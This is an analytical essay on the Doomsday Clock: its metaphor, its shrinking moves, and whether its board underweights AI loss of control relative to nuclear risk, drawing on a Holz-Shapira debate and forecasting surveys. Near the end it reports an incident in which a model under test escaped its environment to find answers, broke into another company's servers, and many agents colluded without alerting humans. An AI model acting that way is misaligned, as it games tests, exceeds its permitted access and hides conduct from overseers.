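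Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, made the same argument a few weeks later in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?* (2023). He called climate change a "slow disaster" that makes the world harder to live in over decades or centuries, with no single moment when everything ends. He said a rising temperature graph would represent it better than a clock. He pointed out that nuclear war does not quite fit the metaphor either, because many people would survive it and have to live with the aftermath.

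Raymond Pierrehumbert, the climate physicist on the board, answered in the Wired essay that every year of emissions means "more bad stuff is baked into the system", so he thinks continued emissions should push the hand towards midnight. He roughly defined a climate midnight as warming that makes the world uninhabitable for about half of humanity, in a passage that sammyo (2023) quoted on MetaFilter in *Unwind the Doomsday Clock?*. The world is not on course for anything close to that, according to the essay, but Pierrehumbert noted that the risk never quite goes away while there are fossil fuels left to burn.

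His definition does give climate change a kind of midnight, but under his other argument each year's emissions move the hand forward, so it must advance every year until the world stops adding carbon dioxide to the air, whatever governments do about nuclear weapons. The board doesn't apply the rule that strictly, and has often left the hand alone while emissions continued. Atmos' *Stop the Clock* explains that a single year's change is not always enough to move it. That is sensible, but it leaves readers unable to tell when the climate has moved the hand. Wellerstein asked when the experts would feel confident enough to turn the Clock back, and for the climate part of the setting there is no obvious answer.

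Pierrehumbert himself rejects the idea that climate doomsday has already arrived. He told Atmos that two degrees of warming would be much worse than one and a half, so there is always something left to save. This is good advice, but a gradual scale would convey it better than a countdown.

### The Bulletin's case for a single Clock

Benedict and Mecklin defend the Clock's wider scope mainly by appealing to the founders. Benedict thinks an interest in all dangerous technologies was "in the DNA of the Bulletin", and the early issues support this. Rabinowitch wrote that the scientists had expected the atom bomb to be "only the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science". On this view, the threats belong together because people made all of them, and adding climate change returned the Bulletin to its original subject.

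According to the conversation, when Benedict took over, nuclear weapons were "fading from the political landscape" and the Bulletin was so short of money that she phoned ten friends to raise about $30,000 for the payroll. Just over a year later she relaunched the Clock with a new design, climate change among the threats, and Stephen Hawking at the announcement. She doesn't say that the Bulletin added climate change to win publicity, and her account of the founders is convincing without that motive. But a Clock about nuclear weapons alone would probably have received less news coverage in 2007.

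Another reason for a single Clock is that the threats affect one another. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* (2024) notes that climate change alters the risk of disease, and that AI could increase the threat from nuclear or biological weapons. AI-generated disinformation could also make it harder for democracies to deal with any other catastrophe.

Dealing with the threats also depends on the same political cooperation. Kelsey Piper (2019), in *Doomsday clock creators*, reported that the Bulletin's reasons for that year's setting included political divisions that made all the other problems harder to solve. According to 404 Media, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa argued at the 2026 announcement that diplomacy and science both need a shared sense of reality to work.

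These are good reasons for one board to study all the threats and discuss them in one statement, but weaker reasons for combining them into one number. The Conversation points out that the World Economic Forum asks around 1,500 experts each year which threats they expect to be greatest over the next two years and the next ten. The Bulletin could similarly publish a separate judgement of each threat alongside the Clock. The argument about cooperation comes closest to justifying a single number, because governments that can't work together will handle all these dangers badly. But if that is the reason for the single number, the Clock would mostly measure the state of international politics, whereas the Bulletin says it measures how close humanity is to catastrophe.

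### Running out of seconds

The hands have moved forward six times since the start of 2017, and the steps have become very small:

| Year | Seconds to midnight | Seconds lost | Share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 180 to 150 | 30 | 16.7% |
| 2018 | 150 to 120 | 30 | 20.0% |
| 2020 | 120 to 100 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 2023 | 100 to 90 | 10 | 10.0% |
| 2025 | 90 to 89 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 2026 | 89 to 85 | 4 | 4.5% |

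The Clock's moves have shrunk even as a share of the time left. The 1998 move, after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, cut the remaining time by 36%, while the 2026 move cut it by 4.5%. The 2026 percentage is one possible answer to Lawyers, Guns & Money, which asked what a four-second change from 89 seconds means. But the Bulletin has never told readers to think in percentages, and few are likely to calculate them.

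The board can always move the Clock closer to midnight without reaching it. If it took 4.5% off the remaining time at each of the next ten moves, the Clock would still stand at about 54 seconds. But nobody can feel the difference between 54 seconds and 51. Wellerstein predicted that the Clock would seem farcical if it started counting in milliseconds. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control expert who wants to keep the Clock, told 404 Media that so close to midnight "you're afraid the metric loses its power". A commenter in the thread started by sammyo compared the Clock to a fire alarm that goes off every day when there are no fires. When 404 Media asked Bell how long the Clock could go on like this, she said, "We go until midnight." The board could move the hands back to make room for later moves, but people would take that as an announcement that the world had become safer.

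Some peace campaigners think the Clock's recent moves are too small for the danger. In *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting*, Benjamin and Davies (2025) complained that the board had warned that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear "at any moment" and then moved the hands by only one second. They suspected the board of hedging so that it would not look foolish if the catastrophe didn't happen. The board had explained why such a small move should still alarm people, but having to explain this makes the warning much weaker.

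Benjamin's organisation, CODEPINK, has made a "Peace Clock" instead, which sets out six steps for the American government. They begin with a ban on weapons in space and a return to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and end with the abolition of all nuclear weapons. Russia and China would have to agree to much of this, and the Peace Clock covers only nuclear war, but it gives people specific policies to ask for.

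## Does the Clock give AI too much weight or too little?

Some people who worry about AI complain that the Bulletin leaves out the danger they fear most, loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Other critics think such fears already get too much attention. The Clock's setting can't resolve this disagreement, so the best evidence is what the board writes about AI and what its chair says when pressed.

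### What the board wrote in January 2026

The main Clock statement has two paragraphs each on nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, and one on AI. The board wrote more about AI in a companion text, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026). It starts with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which people now use in critical processes even though the models still produce made-up information. It then mentions that some researchers fear somebody will use AI to design new pathogens. The Bulletin is firmer in the biosecurity section of the full statement, where it describes AI models that can design working viruses, finds few safeguards against misuse, and concludes that the risk of harm grew over the past year.

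The board considers military AI fairly harmless in logistics and planning but a problem in decisions to fire weapons, especially nuclear ones. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board answered that relying too heavily on "black-box systems", whose reasoning nobody can inspect, could be a serious danger even if a human makes the final decision.

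The board also criticizes the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety, and American officials and industry lobbyists for pressing the European Union to delay or weaken its AI Act. It expects AI to worsen the spread of false information.

The Bulletin doesn't mention loss of control over AI in either the main statement or the companion text. The main statement lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" next to the risks of nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, and only AI gets the word "potential". The board asks governments for guidelines on military AI and for measures against AI-designed biological threats, but for nothing that would slow or restrain the development of more powerful AI. In 2024 it reported that some respected experts feared for human existence, though it called the fear contested. By 2026 it mentioned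 only a "significant public debate" about AI's potential risks.

### Threat multiplier or danger in its own right

Most of what the board wrote treats AI as a threat multiplier, as it had treated information warfare in 2020, rather than as a danger in its own right. Without nuclear weapons, a program that mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles could not start a nuclear war, but an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world, and that nobody could switch off, would be just as dangerous.

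In practice, the risk from AI is hard to separate from the risk from nuclear weapons. Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the Science and Security Board, made this point in a February 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the risk of human extinction from AI. Holz asked whether nuclear weapons or AI would be the cause if an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons hallucinated something and civilisation ended. For climate change, he suggested comparing a world that has the problem with one that doesn't and asking how much the other risks change, a comparison that also works for AI.

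AI can be a major threat even if it only multiplies other threats. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance of a war in the 24 years to 2050 would be about 21%. If AI raised the yearly chance to 1.5%, the total would be about 30%. AI would then have added nine percentage points without escaping human control. Holz has been trying to write a "doomsday equation" along these lines, and he told Shapira that even mild interactions between the threats change the result radically.

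The label matters more for what governments should do. They can reduce the nuclear danger that AI multiplies by keeping AI out of nuclear command, and the biological danger by restricting tools that design viruses. Neither measure would help much against a system that its makers can't switch off. To reduce that danger, governments would have to regulate how companies build AI.

The Bulletin has leaned towards the multiplier view for years. In 2020 its editor, John Mecklin, described the magazine as about 40% nuclear and 40% climate, with disruptive technologies as a sort of "threat multiplier of the first two", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). When the Review asked him in June 2023 whether AI was also a threat by itself, Mecklin said that scientists and policy experts disagreed about whether and when superintelligent machines would exist, and that board members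 had discussed those disagreements.

In February 2024, Rachel Bronson, who then ran the Bulletin, said of AI, "we're not yet convinced that it's existential." She had just co-written a Newsweek article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century", but she said the board was not convinced that AI had become more than a tool that people still controlled. The Bulletin makes the same assumption in its description of itself, printed under the 2026 statement. It writes that its subjects are connected by a belief that "because humans created them, we can control them." People who fear loss of control think AI may be the exception.

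### Shapira's complaint and Holz's answers

Shapira thinks companies may build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a few years, and he puts the chance at about 50% within ten. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system keep the goals its makers intended, especially if it can rewrite its own code. He compares the danger to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in the 1980s because of a mistake in its code, and that its author couldn't recall. Shapira expects somebody to make a similar mistake with a far more capable system. He puts the chance of uncontrollable AI by 2050 at around 50%, compared with 20% for a nuclear war that kills at least half of humanity.

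Shapira also thinks AI differs from the other threats because humanity would not get a second chance. Humanity has managed to survive nuclear weapons so far, and it might gain decades to deal with climate change by cooling the atmosphere artificially, but a superintelligence that has escaped can't be brought back under control. He therefore asked why the Bulletin had never explicitly acknowledged the risk.

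Holz accepted most of the argument. His own estimate for 2050 was roughly 10 to 20%, with large uncertainty, and he was open to a much higher figure. His estimate for the end of civilisation from all causes, over something like a century, was a range centred on 30 or 40%. The two figures cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but uncontrolled AI is evidently a large part of what worries Holz, who chairs the board.

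Shapira went on to describe the 10 to 20% as a chance of everybody dying. But Holz had said he was "more fuzzy" on what would happen after people lost the ability to switch a system off, and wouldn't claim that everyone was then doomed. Holz's figure may be closer to the chance of losing control than of extinction.

On the omission, Holz conceded, "We may not explicitly list it." He said that the board discusses the subject, that it underlies the board's calls for regulation, and that future statements will probably be more specific. He promised to read the statement again. His answer is honest, but people who read only the statement would not learn of this concern. A government official who followed every recommendation in the 2026 statement would do nothing about a danger that Holz gives a 10 to 20% chance.

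Holz's better defence was that the board looks mainly at what changed over the past year and tries not to make predictions. It can reason about nuclear weapons from the history of the Cold War, whereas AI comes with a "cloud of uncertainty". The board's treatment of mirror life weakens this defence. The same main statement had a full paragraph on bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which might spread through every ecosystem because nothing in nature could stop them. Nobody has made any, but the board still called them a potentially existential threat and asked governments to prevent their creation.

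A self-replicating organism that nobody can stop is a close biological equivalent of Shapira's escaped AI, and Holz put AI "in the same bucket" while explaining mirror life. But thirty-eight scientists from nine countries had published a detailed assessment of mirror life and agreed on a recommendation, while AI researchers are much more divided. Shapira mentioned that Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known scientists, puts the risk of doom below 0.1%. The board has good reason to report this disagreement, as it did in 2024, but not to leave AI out.

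Holz argued more successfully against ranking AI far above other threats. One person could start a nuclear war within the hour, using weapons that already exist. He thinks the odds of surviving the Cold War were worse than even, so having survived it is little evidence that muddling through works. The New START treaty had expired the week before the debate, and he sees no stable balance among three nuclear powers if each wants to match the other two combined. Shapira agreed that people vastly underrate nuclear risk. When Shapira predicted that innovation would solve environmental problems, Holz asked why it wouldn't solve the problems of AI too. Shapira replied that inventors learn from failures, but the first failure with superintelligence may leave no chance to try again. Holz answered that the climate also responds too slowly for people to wait and see.

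Holz would welcome a pause in AI development and thinks it would probably make the world better off, though he wouldn't rely on getting one. He also agreed when Shapira quoted Jon Wolfsthal, another board member, who had praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Wolfsthal found compelling its argument that superhuman AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Holz called this "consistent with what we say in our statement", because the board also wants governments to act, but it is consistent only in that very general sense.

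The day after the announcement, Bryan Walsh compared the Clock with a 19,000-word essay that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had published that same week. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely. In Vox's *Who do you believe about the end of the world?* (2026), Walsh asked whether people should listen to "the prophets shouting outside the gates" or to "the high priest who also runs the temple". Walsh had earlier judged nuclear war the most pressing of the human-made risks, in *What the Doomsday Clock is really counting down to* (2022).

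Amodei knows far more than the board about what AI companies are building, but he also earns money from it, so the board's independence is useful. Holz told Shapira that the people with the most to gain from AI shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable. But independent experts can act as a check on the companies only if they address the danger that the companies describe.

### Who thinks AI gets too much weight?

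Hardly anyone seems to have published a detailed case against AI's place on the Clock. A writer at Lawyers, Guns & Money doubted that one measure could cover both AI and nuclear weapons, but that is an objection to combining the two more than to AI. The critics who come closest attack talk of AI doom in general. The linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that AI companies warn of monsters to distract people from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of public information. The Bulletin quoted her in its news coverage that year.

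In September, Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Two weeks later, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the tech world was imagining doomsdays and ignoring a real one that had just arisen between nuclear powers. Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made a similar argument in the Guardian, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), which noted that nobody had independently verified the evidence they cited. Bender and Gebru think policymakers worry too much about superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings.

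These critics would probably find the 2026 Clock statement fairly agreeable. The board wrote about the errors, propaganda and military uses that concern them, and left out superintelligence, which they regard as a distraction. If somebody confirms that AI nearly caused a war between the United States and China, the board's warning about command systems will look prescient. So the critics' argument is about what the board should write about AI, and gives no reason to remove AI from the Clock.

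In 2024 IMD, a Swiss business school, launched an AI Safety Clock that covers only loss of control, initially set at 29 minutes to midnight. Gizmodo attacked it that year, quoting the Bulletin's caution about AI and bioweapons. A separate clock for AI avoids mixing threats, but nobody can check its 29 minutes any better than the Doomsday Clock's 85 seconds. The gap between the two settings also doesn't mean that AI is the smaller danger, because the clocks don't use a common unit.

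### AI beside nuclear war

Probability estimates are a rougher guide than anyone would like, but they at least allow a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament in 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). It asked superforecasters, who have good records on shorter-range questions, and specialists in each risk about the period up to 2100. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median answers:

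| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Both groups thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, while the specialists thought AI somewhat more likely to cause one. Much of the disagreement over AI's weight therefore depends on what midnight means. Shapira talks about extinction, for which AI looks like the greater threat. Holz told him that the board means the end of civilisation, possibly with survivors who have lost electricity and functioning governments. By that standard, the case for giving nuclear war as much weight as AI is much stronger.

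The figures are old for this subject, and people who specialise in a danger may have chosen to study it because it frightened them. Still, neither group's answers would justify treating AI as a minor risk compared with nuclear war.

An October 2026 study in the medical journal The Lancet also grouped AI with nuclear war. It found that both threaten humanity with extinction this century, although the likelihood of either remains low, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). This supports AI's place on the Clock. It supports Shapira's argument less, because malicious use means people doing harm with AI, which the board already covers in its passages on pathogens and disinformation.

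### The January text ten months later

The board's worry about errors and military use has held up well. In July 2026 Nobel laureates and religious leaders met at the Vatican and warned that the "AI-nuke nexus" was eroding human control over existential decisions, the Bulletin reported in *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026). On 2 October the Bulletin published *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin (2026). They argue that today's systems could cause a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. For this to happen, they write, "AI need not launch a weapon, recommend a strike, or intend harm."

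This is the most persuasive form of the threat multiplier argument because it requires no new technology. Since the failure here is human, a promise to keep a human in charge of the final decision offers limited reassurance.

The silence about loss of control is harder to defend now. Slovic and Lin open with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Philbrick (2026) reported in Slate's newsletter. His warning is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's essay, because he had given up his job. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the odds of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Tang, 2026, *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*).

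Audrey Tang, a friend of both men, also describes an incident from the summer that bears more directly on the board's text. A model that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment to find the answers and broke into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of AI agents colluded, and none tried to alert a human. The incident was a small but real case of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI's self-improvement. The Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that by September several executives had endorsed slowing down, which intensified the argument about doom scenarios.

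The systems had also changed a great deal. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that pace held all year, the length grew roughly sevenfold between the Clock announcement and METR's report. A system that does longer tasks works for longer between human checks, so any failure of control has more time to do damage, though the ability to do longer tasks doesn't prove that a system would resist its makers.

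The board couldn't have known in January what would happen in July, and it might reasonably have thought the evidence was thin. Holz, at least, has become more emphatic in public. In September he called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the Manhattan Project, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026). Asked about researchers who put the chance of extinction at about 10%, he said it was good that the world could finally discuss such risks. The board usually judges the changes of the past year, which gave it some excuse for leaving loss of control out of the 2026 statement but would be a reason to include it in January 2027.
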